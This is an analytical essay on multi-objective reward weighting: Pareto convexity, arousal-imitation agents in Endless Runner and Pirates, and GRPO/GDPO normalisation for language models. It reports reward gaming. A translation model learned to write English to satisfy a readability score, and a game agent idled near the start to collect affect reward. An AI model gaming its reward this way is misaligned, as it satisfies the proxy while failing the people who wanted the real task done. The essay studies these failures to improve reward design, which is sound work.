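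The two solutions were the extremes, with discounted treasure and time values of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). For the weighted sum, the switching weight is enough to explain this, though Shah and Jeewa suspect that scalarisation is biased towards certain regions. If w is the weight on the time objective, the switching weight is w* = 17.61/(17.61 + 7.64), or about 0.70. The submarine should go to the distant treasure at the seven of the 11 weights that fall below w*, and to the near one at the other four. At w*, both extremes have a total of about −0.39. The best of the four intermediate solutions whose values Shah and Jeewa give has a total of about −1.40, so none of the four is best at any weight, and a finer grid of weights wouldn't have found them.

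These results come from one grid that was built to have a concave front, so they don't show how common such fronts are. In a second test with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. Even in that test, 64 combinations of weights produced at most 14 different solutions.

### The reply: randomised policies fill the dents

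The objection assumes that the agent must always play the same one of A, B or C. Suppose it plays A in one game out of three, chosen at random, and B in the rest. Its average rewards are (0.7, 0.7), which dominates C. Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between A and B. Once we allow such policies, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, so the weighted sum loses nothing by excluding it. Similarly, in Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine that tosses a coin to choose between the two extreme routes averages about (9.8, −4.8), which dominates the intermediate solution that Pareto Q-learning missed, at (6.78, −7.46).

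A coin toss before each game gives these averages in any game, but the agent has to remember the result. Stationary policies don't need this memory, because they choose actions with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lu and colleagues proved that the set of returns these policies can attain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite time horizon and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some choice of weights.

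The original proof, in Appendix B of their paper, first shows that if a policy is not best under any weights, including negative ones, then small changes to its action probabilities can move its returns in any direction. We can therefore start from one such policy and keep adjusting its probabilities so that its returns move in a straight line to those of another. The points at the edge of the set follow as limits.

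Appendix C gives a second proof, using a result Kallenberg published in 1983. Each policy spends some share of its time, discounted like the rewards, taking each action in each state. T and H are both weighted sums of these shares. If we average the shares of two policies, the stationary policy that chooses actions in each state in proportion to their averaged shares produces exactly those averages. Its returns are therefore the average of the two policies' returns.

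Parts of the result are older. Lu and colleagues credit Feinberg and Shwartz with proving convexity in 1995 for policies that may change over time, and Vamplew's group with similar results for random mixtures of deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the result to problems without discounting, where the objective is the agent's long-run average reward. The extension holds if, under every stationary policy, the agent ends up circulating in a single group of states.

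A formula gives the mixing probabilities, which can differ from the weights on the two policies' average rewards. Suppose policies A and B differ in one state, and A visits that state twice as often as B does. To get one third of A's average rewards plus two thirds of B's, the agent should take A's action in that state half the time.

### Attainable is not the same as found

The reply has persuaded some researchers. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, repeat the objection but still use a weighted sum, citing the convexity proof. The proof only shows that a point like (0.7, 0.7) exists and is best at some weight, and training an agent to reach it is harder.

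At w = 0.5, A, B and every mixture of the two tie with a total of 0.7, so a solver may return A or B alone. At w = 0.49 the best policy is A alone, and at w = 0.51 it is B alone. Randomising doesn't help with a weighted sum, because adding the rewards together leaves only one objective, and *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that randomising can't improve the best value of a single objective.

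Lu and colleagues point out that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the attainable set, while almost all the Pareto-optimal points lie between corners. Even at exactly the right weight, policies tie, and they expect an algorithm to return an arbitrary one of them. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, likewise warn that such ties leave the target ambiguous and can make the solution switch abruptly as the weight changes. So a weaker form of the objection still holds. A weighted sum can represent every worthwhile compromise if policies may randomise, but adjusting w is a poor way to reach most of them.

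Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for acting randomly. The bonus makes the straight edges of the attainable set curve outwards, so each weight has a single best point, which moves smoothly along the front as w changes instead of jumping. (A KL penalty towards human actions has a similar smoothing effect, described in a later section.) The bonus also changes the problem the agent is solving, and in a test on a simulated hopping robot, final performance dropped when the bonus was at its strongest setting.

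An agent that chooses randomly between A and B for each game averages (0.7, 0.7), but no single game has those scores. Two-thirds of its games are fairly human-like, and the rest are strong play with little resemblance to a person's. A studio that wants every simulated session to be moderately human-like could reasonably prefer C, even though C is worse on average.

The convexity result is little help with the arousal experiments that use Go-Explore, because those searches produce fixed routes. The front for fixed routes can have dents, and even a perfect search would not choose a route like C at any weight.

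## What happened when the weight was moved from 0 to 1 in a simple game?

Barthet and colleagues trained *Endless Runner* agents at five weights, w = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and kept everything else the same. A player of this game gains one point for every three seconds of running, or 40 over the two minutes, and earns the rest from coins. A collision subtracts ten points, which cancels thirty seconds of running. It also returns the avatar to its default speed and destroys nearby objects. The task reward T is the total score divided by the best possible score, which is the points for running plus those for every coin on the course. The human reward H measures how close the agent's looked-up arousal is, on average, to the mean trace of the players, who recorded 112 sessions in total.

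Those players met objects at random intervals. For the agents, the researchers fixed the sequence of objects and let the search reload any moment it had already reached. In each run, the search picked a stored moment at random 4,000 times, and each time tried up to 20 random actions from there. The agent could move up, move down or stay in its lane, with or without an attack. The researchers kept the best route from each run. They did five runs at each weight, and five of purely random play as a baseline. The agents were not trained for random conditions, so each result is a fixed route that would probably fail if the obstacles moved.

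### The results

The table gives the mean over five runs with its 95% confidence interval. The last column is the blended reward, computed with the weight used to train the agent.

| Player | Task reward T | Human reward H | Blended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, w = 0 | 0.79 ± 0.0474 | 0.72 ± 0.0126 | 0.79 ± 0.0474 |
| Agent, w = 0.25 | 0.73 ± 0.0818 | 0.73 ± 0.0181 | 0.73 ± 0.0569 |
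| Agent, w = 0.5 | 0.74 ± 0.0741 | 0.74 ± 0.0145 | 0.74 ± 0.0311 |
| Agent, w = 0.75 | 0.69 ± 0.0658 | 0.76 ± 0.0147 | 0.74 ± 0.0082 |
| Agent, w = 1 | 0.25 ± 0.1335 | 0.79 ± 0.0056 | 0.79 ± 0.0056 |
| Random play | 0.03 ± 0.1012 | 0.75 ± 0.0074 | – |
| Average human | 0.70 ± 0.0467 | 0.77 ± 0.0131 | – |

Raising w from 0 to 0.75 lowers the task reward by 0.10, and raising it to 1 lowers the task reward by another 0.44. The human reward rises by only 0.07 over the whole range. Barthet and colleagues conclude that blending in the arousal reward causes a minor drop in performance that leaves the agent competitive with people. The agent at w = 0.75 best supports this conclusion, since it is within 0.01 of the average human on both rewards.

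The trade-off below w = 1 seems real, though five runs are barely enough to detect it. Between w = 0 and w = 0.75, H rises by 0.04 and T falls by 0.10, with uncertainties of about ±0.02 and ±0.08 respectively if the runs are independent. The differences between neighbouring weights in that range are too small to interpret.

People saw each obstacle once and had to react in real time, while the search could go back and try again thousands of times. The agent's average score of 0.79, against 0.70 for people, therefore shows that the search found good routes, not that the agent has faster reactions or better judgement than a person.

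Human players' H was also lower than one might expect, at 0.77. This means that the typical player's arousal was 0.23 away from the average player's. The agent at w = 1 was closer to the average, at 0.21 away. Raising H above 0.77 makes the agent more average, and there is no clear reason to count that as more human.

### Scoring every agent under every weight

If each search had found the best route for its own weight, no other agent could score higher at that weight. Barthet and colleagues did not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their means. Each entry below is (1 − w)T + wH for the player in that row.

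| Player | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 | w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trained at w = 0 | 0.790 | 0.773 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.720 |
| Agent trained at w = 0.25 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Agent trained at w = 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Agent trained at w = 0.75 | 0.690 | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| Agent trained at w = 1 | 0.250 | 0.385 | 0.520 | 0.655 | 0.790 |
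| Random play | 0.030 | 0.210 | 0.390 | 0.570 | 0.750 |
| Average human | 0.700 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.753 | 0.770 |

At w = 0.5, the agent trained on score alone gets a blended reward of 0.755, compared with 0.740 for the agent trained for that weight. The gap is wider at w = 0.25 (0.773 against 0.730). Both gaps are within the reported uncertainty (±0.031 at w = 0.5 and ±0.057 at w = 0.25), so they could be due to chance. But there's no sign that training on the blend at either weight led to a higher blended reward than ignoring arousal.

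The task reward also rises slightly between w = 0.25 and w = 0.5, from 0.73 to 0.74, which would not happen with perfect optimisation. At w = 0.25, the agent trained at w = 0.5 has a higher weighted sum than the agent trained at w = 0.25, so the search at w = 0.25 did not find the best agent. Again, the difference is well within the noise.

### Where the behaviour changes

The switching-weight formula roughly estimates the weights at which the agent should change its play. The w = 0.75 agent gets 0.10 less task reward than the w = 0 agent and 0.04 more human reward, so the switching weight is 0.10/0.14, or about 0.71. The w = 1 agent gets 0.44 less task reward than the w = 0.75 agent and 0.03 more human reward, so the next switching weight is 0.44/0.47, or about 0.94.

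The w = 0.25 and w = 0.5 agents don't change this. The mean rewards at w = 0.5 lie exactly halfway between those at w = 0 and w = 0.75, so all three agents tie at a weight of 0.71 and the w = 0.5 agent is never the single best choice. The w = 0.25 agent is worse than the w = 0.5 agent on both rewards. A perfect optimiser limited to these five agents would play for score up to w = 0.71, give up a little score for a slightly better arousal match between 0.71 and 0.94, and abandon good play only above 0.94. About four fifths of the total loss in task reward would come at that last switch.

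The estimate of 0.71 is very uncertain. Setting both differences to the ends of their confidence intervals gives a range of 0.25 to 0.90. The estimate of 0.94 is less uncertain, with a range of about 0.86 to 0.98, because the loss of task reward is much larger than the gain in human reward.

Both numbers also assume that there were no better routes to find. This is doubtful at w = 1, where the score doesn't count, so the search doesn't favor higher-scoring routes among those that match arousal equally well. A route at (0.60, 0.79), if one exists, would match arousal as well as the w = 1 agent and score far more points. The switch to it from the w = 0.75 agent would come at 0.09/0.12 = 0.75, and the loss of task reward would be 0.09 instead of 0.44. The collapse might then happen only at w = 1. The experiment can't distinguish this from a collapse at 0.94 because no weights were tested between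 0.75 and 1.

The search method may have added to the collapse. Each cell in the archive records the avatar's lane and whether the near, middle and far parts of each lane are empty, hold an item or hold an obstacle. That makes at most 2 × 3⁶ = 1,458 cells, and none records the time, so the game can reach the same cell after ten seconds and again after a hundred. When the reward is the score, the later route usually has more points and replaces the earlier one, but when the reward is an average of arousal matches so far, a short route with a lucky start can stay in the archive even after longer routes reach the same cell.

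*Generative Personas* reports that in the racing game *Solid Rally*, agents trained only to match beginners' arousal settled on a short route that ended before the time limit. In their 2021 study, Barthet and colleagues suspected that the arousal reward alone gave the agent little reason to explore, but they had not studied the archive closely enough to confirm this.

### Why random play matches players' arousal

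Random play scores surprisingly high for arousal, at 0.75. An agent pressing buttons at random hits enough obstacles to cancel nearly all its points, yet it matches the average player's arousal better than the agents at w = 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Only the w = 1 agent clearly beats it, and by just 0.04.

Chance alone could produce an H of about 0.75. Suppose the target is always 0.5 and the lookup returns any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The average distance from the target is then 0.25, so H is 0.75. If the target rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7, H is about 0.74. We don't know whether the lookup behaved like this in *Endless Runner*, but a score of 0.75 isn't evidence that an agent resembles a person.

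Barthet and colleagues thought the matching task was too easy, partly because *Endless Runner* offers few choices and every agent ran through much the same sequence of objects. The agents therefore visited few distinct states, and the lookup probably returned a narrow range of arousal values. Searching only a subset of the human sessions narrowed the range further. The researchers saw the small confidence intervals as a symptom of this. For random play, the interval is ±0.10 for the task reward but narrower than ±0.01 for the human reward.

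The target is also easy to stay close to. Averaging over all the players smooths out individual reactions and leaves a rise over time in this game, which Melhart and colleagues attribute to the increasing speed. They also counted 78% of the three-second steps in individual players' *Endless Runner* traces as stable, close to the figure for all nine games. If dodging an obstacle or missing a coin seldom moved a player's cursor, an agent can't change its arousal match much by choosing between them.

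Averaging over the whole route has a similar effect. An agent can reach a high H early in the game, when the average covers only a few windows, and Barthet and colleagues found that even random actions then kept H high. They suggested measuring similarity over a shorter period, and expected a more complex and exciting game to separate the agents better.

Later results from *Solid Rally* suggest that a harder game is not enough to stop random play from scoring well on arousal. *Generative Personas* used this continuous driving game with the five-neighbour lookup and squared closeness, and random play still scored surprisingly well. The paper notes that the mean traces were fairly stable and stayed near 0.5. *Play with Emotion* measured agreement in the same game with a concordance correlation, which is high only if two traces rise and fall together and at similar levels. Random play scored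 0.12, compared with 0.75 for the matching agent, so the choice of measure seems to matter a great deal. The 2021 study reports only average closeness, so it is unclear whether its w = 1 agent followed the rise in players' arousal or just stayed near the middle.

This limits what we can conclude from the sweep about human-likeness. The weight affects the arousal reward in the expected direction, but the full improvement from the score-only agent to the arousal-only agent is 0.07 on a scale where random play gets 0.75. Nobody watched the agents and judged whether they played like people, so we don't know if a gain of that size would be noticeable.

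### Later experiments with other weights

Later studies of affect rewards in games have used fewer weights. For *Generative Personas*, Barthet and colleagues tested only 0, 0.5 and 1 in *Solid Rally*, with three runs at each. Both of their rewards were for imitation, so this is not a direct repeat, but the final scores follow the same pattern. Across the four groups of players that the agents imitated, the average score was 13.3 to 15.0 points out of 16 with no weight on arousal (w = 0), 13.7 to 14.7 at w = 0.5, and 2.7 to 11.0 with all the weight on arousal (w = 1). The sharp drop could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

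The switch doesn't always happen at such a high weight. *Affectively Framework* used the same three weights, but with a reward for raising arousal. In its platform game *Pirates*, the agent at w = 0.5 stayed near the start, where human players had reported large increases in arousal, and scored no points in any of the 30 evaluation runs. The agent at w = 0 reached 28% of the maximum. The switch in *Pirates* therefore happened somewhere below 0.5, so the 0.94 from *Endless Runner* can't be used to predict where it will happen in other games or with other affect rewards.

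Research on cooperation gives some idea of what a finer sweep might reveal. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and maximise (1 − λ) times their own payoff plus λ times their partner's. This is also a weighted sum of two rewards, though it involves no imitation or human data. With the payoffs they used, if the partner defects, cooperating in a single round lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 4, so the switching weight, above which cooperating gives the higher weighted sum, is 0.2. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 points and the partner gains 3, so the switching weight is 0.4.

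When both agents had the same λ, Albarracin and colleagues found that cooperation increased sharply but continuously as λ rose. The increase was continuous instead of sudden because their agents choose the better action with high probability, not certainty. The position of the boundary also depended on the path the agents took to reach it. Testing *Endless Runner* at 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95 could show whether its task reward also changes continuously or drops all at once.

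## Why does putting both rewards on a 0 to 1 scale not make them count equally?

In 2021, Barthet and colleagues scaled both *Endless Runner* rewards to between 0 and 1 to avoid uneven weighting. This gives the two rewards the same limits, but an agent's choices depend on how much of each reward it can gain or lose. If good play can raise the task reward by 0.5 and careful matching can raise the human reward by only 0.05, the task reward has ten times as much influence at w = 0.5.

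Rescaling a reward has exactly the same effect as changing the weight. Suppose we multiply H by a positive number c. The agent now maximises

(1 − w)T + wcH

Dividing this by (1 − w) + wc doesn't change which policy is best, because it divides every policy's total by the same number. The multipliers on T and H then add up to 1 again, and the new mixing weight is

w′ = wc / [(1 − w) + wc]

Starting from w = 0.5, doubling H has the same effect as raising w to 0.67, and multiplying H by ten has the same effect as raising it to 0.91. Only w = 0 and w = 1 are unaffected by rescaling. The choice of scale therefore partly determines the weight, and a statement like "we weighted the two equally" means little without the scale.

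### The range that training reaches

A reward's effective range is the difference between its values for the worst and best policies that training produces. Among the trained *Endless Runner* agents, the mean task reward ran from 0.25 to 0.79, a range of 0.54, while the mean human reward ran from 0.72 to 0.79, a range of 0.07. With weight w on the human reward and 1 − w on the task reward, the two ranges contribute equally to the weighted sum when (1 − w) × 0.54 = w × 0.07, which gives w = 0.54/0.61, or about 0.89.

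If we divide each reward by its effective range, the weights that Barthet and colleagues tested, w = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, become 0.04, 0.11 and 0.28. All three blends therefore gave the score more weight than imitation, even though the original weights were evenly spaced.

The figure of 0.89 is rough, and given the confidence intervals it could be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.92. It also depends on the arousal-only agent's very low score. If that agent had scored 0.60 with the same arousal match, the range of the task reward would have been only 0.19 and the balancing weight would have been 0.73.

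Giving the two rewards equal influence also doesn't produce an agent that plays halfway between the score-only agent and the arousal-only agent. The weight that equalizes influence, 0.89, is also the switching weight between those two agents, so they tie there with a total of about 0.73. At that same weight, the agent trained at w = 0.75 gets a higher total, 0.75, and it plays much more like the score-only agent.

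The human reward has a short range partly because no agent can score 0. If the players' average arousal stays at 0.5, no value between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.5 away from it, so even the worst possible agent gets an H of 0.5. Random play already gets about 0.75, so training can raise H only from there to 1.

### Totals and running averages

The two *Endless Runner* rewards also build up differently. The task reward is a running total, so it can only become high late in the game, while the human reward is a running average, so it can be high almost from the start.

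This affects the search when two routes of different lengths reach the same Go-Explore cell. A route that takes 100 seconds may have a task reward several tenths higher than one that takes 20, while their human rewards may differ by only a few hundredths. When the rewards are blended, the longer route will usually win because its combined score is higher.

Each window also affects the average arousal match less as the number of windows grows. Improving the match in one window from 0.6 to 1 raises the average by 0.04 if there have been ten windows, but by only 0.004 if there have been a hundred. A coin adds the same amount to the task reward whenever the agent collects it. This difference distorts only the comparisons between unfinished routes, because early and late windows count the same in the final average, but the search makes those comparisons throughout.

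### One weight in three games

*Affectively Framework* provides the clearest evidence that w = 0.5 has no fixed meaning. For that paper, Barthet and colleagues trained agents on three games in 2024. *Pirates* is a platformer with coins worth 10 points and power-ups worth 20. *Heist* is a first-person shooter with 25 enemies worth 20 points each. In *Solid Rally*, the agent drives three laps and gets a point for each of 24 waypoints.

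Beginners rarely score points, so the researchers added smaller rewards to guide the agent. In *Pirates* it gained 0.1 for each step to the right and lost 5 for dying. In *Heist* it gained 1 for entering a new area and between −1 and 1 depending on whether it faced the nearest enemy. In *Solid Rally* it gained up to 1 per step for driving fast towards the next waypoint. The researchers normalised this task reward using its extreme values in each game, but the agent received the affect reward, for raising arousal, only once every three seconds.

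They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy through limited updates, and kept its default settings. For each game and each value of w (0, 0.5 and 1), they trained one agent for a million steps and then evaluated it over 30 runs. The table shows the final score (as a share of the maximum) and the average affect reward, each with a 95% confidence interval.

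| Player | *Pirates* score | *Pirates* affect | *Heist* score | *Heist* affect | *Solid Rally* score | *Solid Rally* affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w = 0 | 0.278 ± 0.031 | 0.508 ± 0.016 | 0.108 ± 0.009 | 0.518 ± 0.021 | 0.413 ± 0.052 | 0.416 ± 0.034 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.827 ± 0.010 | 0.045 ± 0.002 | 0.581 ± 0.021 | 0.653 ± 0.052 | 0.385 ± 0.028 |
| w = 1 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.863 ± 0.012 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.850 ± 0.010 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.592 ± 0.017 |
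| Random | 0.080 ± 0.013 | 0.578 ± 0.019 | 0.027 ± 0.013 | 0.594 ± 0.027 | 0.007 ± 0.006 | 0.397 ± 0.013 |
| Humans | 0.476 ± 0.036 | 0.501 ± 0.038 | 0.461 ± 0.039 | 0.496 ± 0.036 | 0.795 ± 0.029 | 0.496 ± 0.038 |

At w = 0.5, the *Pirates* agent scored nothing and behaved almost like the arousal-only agent. At the same weight, the *Solid Rally* agent scored more than the agent trained on score alone and had the lowest affect reward in that game.

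Barthet and colleagues attribute this to one reward being easier to follow than the other. In *Pirates*, the agent could earn a high affect reward without leaving the start of the level. It explored further at first, reaching a score of 0.106 within its first 50 episodes, but soon settled near the start. They argue that the task reward in *Solid Rally* was richer and less likely to lead the agent into a dead end, so it overpowered the affect reward. The *Heist* agent ended up between these extremes, but they think the game was too hard to learn in the time allowed.

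Judging by the reward formulas, scaling seems to have made the difference larger. Suppose the normalisation is linear and runs from the worst single step to the best. In *Pirates*, the worst step is a death, at about −5, and the best is picking up a power-up while moving right, at 20.1. Each ordinary step to the right is then worth 0.1/25.1, or about 0.004, so one affect reward of 0.8 is worth about 200 such steps. In *Solid Rally*, the worst step is worth about 0 and the best about 2, so fast driving can earn up to 0.5 on every step. The task reward for ordinary play would be more than a hundred times larger in *Solid Rally* than in *Pirates*, although both rewards run from 0 to 1 in both games.

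Because only the game clock triggers the affect reward, the agent also has to work out which of its actions in the last few seconds earned it. Barthet and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest repeating the last affect value at every step until the next one arrives. That would fill the gaps but also multiply the total affect reward. If the agent acted ten times a second, each value would count 30 times, and a nominal w of 0.5 would have the effect of 30/31, or about 0.97. To keep the original balance, w would have to drop to about 0.03.

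The results support the claim that the same weight can favour different rewards, but they are weaker evidence for any particular explanation. Each game and weight had only one training run, so the intervals show variation in an agent's play, not variation between training runs. The blended *Solid Rally* agent came fairly close to the human players' scores, but every other agent scored well below them. Some of the differences may reflect when a short training run happened to stop.

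### When a constant changes the best policy

Multiplying a reward changes its weight. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same number of steps, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. If the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the constant rewards or penalizes it for prolonging the episode.

Suppose an agent earns 1 − |h − a| in each window, where |h − a| is its mismatch with players' arousal. An episode of 40 windows with an average mismatch of 0.2 earns 32, and an episode of 10 windows with an average mismatch of 0.1 earns 9. If the reward is −|h − a| instead, the longer episode gets −8 and the shorter one gets −1, so the preference reverses even though the two rewards contain the same information about arousal.

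Researchers already know about this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a second model's judgement of the agent. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes survival bias, caused by rewards that are always positive, from termination bias, caused by rewards that are always negative, and proposes a reward that can take either sign. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that heavy penalties can push an agent to end an episode by the quickest route, for example by dying, without finishing the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) learns a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that stopping early doesn't automatically count as zero.

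Scaling to a range of 0 to 1 can add such a constant by accident. If the −5 for dying in *Pirates* becomes 0, a step on which nothing happens becomes 5/25.1, or about 0.2. This makes no difference when the session is fixed at two minutes. But if reaching the exit ended the session, the agent would lose about 0.2 for each remaining step, so it could earn more by waiting beside the exit. The *Endless Runner* arousal reward avoids this problem because it is an average, and adding a constant raises every route's average by the same amount.

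### Normalising each reward before adding them

Researchers who train language models face the same difficulty when they want, for example, answers that are both correct and short. Many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question, called rollouts, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. When there are several rewards, researchers usually add them up and then normalise the sum.

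Two rewards on a 0 to 1 scale can still vary by different amounts, and *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the more variable reward dominates when they are added. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. If we normalise each reward separately before adding them, both correlations are 0.71.

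In their translation experiment, two rewards with similar scales still counted unequally. They trained a Llama language model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Before training, it averaged 0.65 on accuracy and 0.67 on readability, but readability varied more between answers, a difference they show for another model trained in the same way. Training on the summed reward raised readability to 0.90 and lowered accuracy to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote English, which the readability formula scored highly. When the rewards were normalised separately, accuracy averaged 0.69 and readability 0.66. An AI judge that played no part in training preferred the separately normalised model to the original in 69% of cases, but preferred the summed-reward model to the original in only 36%.

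*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, points out another problem with normalising the sum: it gives distinct outcomes the same advantage. Its example has two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so an answer's total can be 0, 1 or 2.

Suppose two answers have total rewards of 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. The second answer gets the same advantage whether it satisfies both rewards or only one.

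Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group before adding them. If the two answers differ on only one reward, that reward contributes ±0.71 and the other contributes nothing. If one answer scores higher on both, the contributions add up to ±1.41.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages if we add first (GRPO) | Advantages if we normalise first (GDPO) |
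| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO multiplies each reward's advantage by its weight before adding them together, so a weight of 0.5 applies to a reward that already has the same spread as the others within each group. It then normalises the summed advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow as the designer adds more rewards.

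GDPO doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and expect non-zero advantages. But the normalised values are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which cancel exactly when the weights are equal, though unequal weights would separate the third answer from the first two.

GDPO's gains were modest in its first experiment, which trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for the right format and one for the right call. For the smallest model, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 80.7% and 76.3%, respectively. Summing the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but models trained that way never learned the format.

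The benefit was larger in image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, applied GDPO to this task with rewards that vary continuously instead of being 0 or 1. The full system scored 52.0 on a test of correctness and completeness. Normalising the sum instead of using GDPO lowered the score to 38.0, below the 43.3 the model scored before any of this training.

Even when each reward is normalised separately, the designer still has to choose their weights. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *DECOMPOSER*, used GDPO to train a model that turns music files into readable computer code. They compared several weights for readability and chose 0.5, against 1 for faithfulness, because higher values made the code easier to read but the music too unfaithful to the original.

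### When one reward is easier to earn

Two rewards with equal spread can still differ in how hard they are to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another reward of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. In the training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell before recovering.

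They then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which reduced length's share of the total weight from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.33 and 0.2. At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the proportion of overlong answers barely changed. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, it changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. The model clearly started to write longer answers only when the weight was 0.25.

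The switching weight helps explain this. If the model can meet the length limit with almost no loss of correctness, the switching weight on length is very small.

Liu and colleagues had more success changing the reward itself. They gave a short answer no reward unless it was correct. The table gives the results on AIME with equal weights.

| Model | Length reward | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
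| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | For any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | For short correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | For short correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the original model's accuracy, and it still removed most of the overlong answers. The conditional reward also made the weight on length easier to use, because lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the proportion of overlong answers instead of barely changing it.

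A similar condition in *Pirates* could withhold the affect reward until the agent had made some progress through the level, which would remove the incentive to stand near the start. But an agent that never met the condition would learn nothing from the affect reward. Liu and colleagues started with a model that could already solve more than half the problems, whereas the *Pirates* agent started with no skill.

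*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, also recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct. It reports that a GDPO run with five rewards failed because normalising every reward diluted the correctness signal. This is a real risk, since correctness accounts for only a fifth of the total variance when five uncorrelated rewards have equal spread. However, one of the three later variants crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence against the method itself.

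### What should we divide by?

All these methods divide a reward by some measure of its size, and each measure fails in its own way.

| Divide by | What it equalises | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical limits | The best and worst imaginable rewards | Most of the scale may be unreachable, or a rare event may set its length |
| Observed range | The best and worst policies found | It needs trained policies first, and one unusual run can change it |
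| Standard deviation | The typical spread between attempts | It magnifies noise when a reward is nearly constant |
| Value estimates | The average size of the expected return | It depends on the level of the return, which a constant can change |

The observed range comes closest to the effective range, but it depends on which policies we include. Adding random play to the *Endless Runner* agents widens the range of the task reward from 0.54 to 0.76 and raises the balancing weight from 0.89 to 0.92. If we update the range during training, the objective changes each time the agent gets a reward outside the previous range.

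Standard deviation depends less on a single extreme value, but dividing by it can turn tiny differences into large ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups of answers, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the rewards in both groups become −1, 0 and 1. In the paper's diagnostic run, training improved faster without the division.

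The problem is worse if the small differences are only noise. For example, three *Endless Runner* routes might have human rewards of 0.749, 0.750 and 0.751, differing only because of which recorded player happened to be the nearest match. Their task rewards are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which reflect real differences in play. After normalisation both sets become −1, 0 and 1, so at w = 0.5 the noise in the matching has as much influence as the task reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a formal version of this problem for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in each update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

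Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on this constant to stabilize a reward that hardly varies within a group. The constant works if every value is identical, because the result is then zero, but it does little for the three routes above. A constant of 0.0001, the value that *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses, reduces the noise by only 9%.

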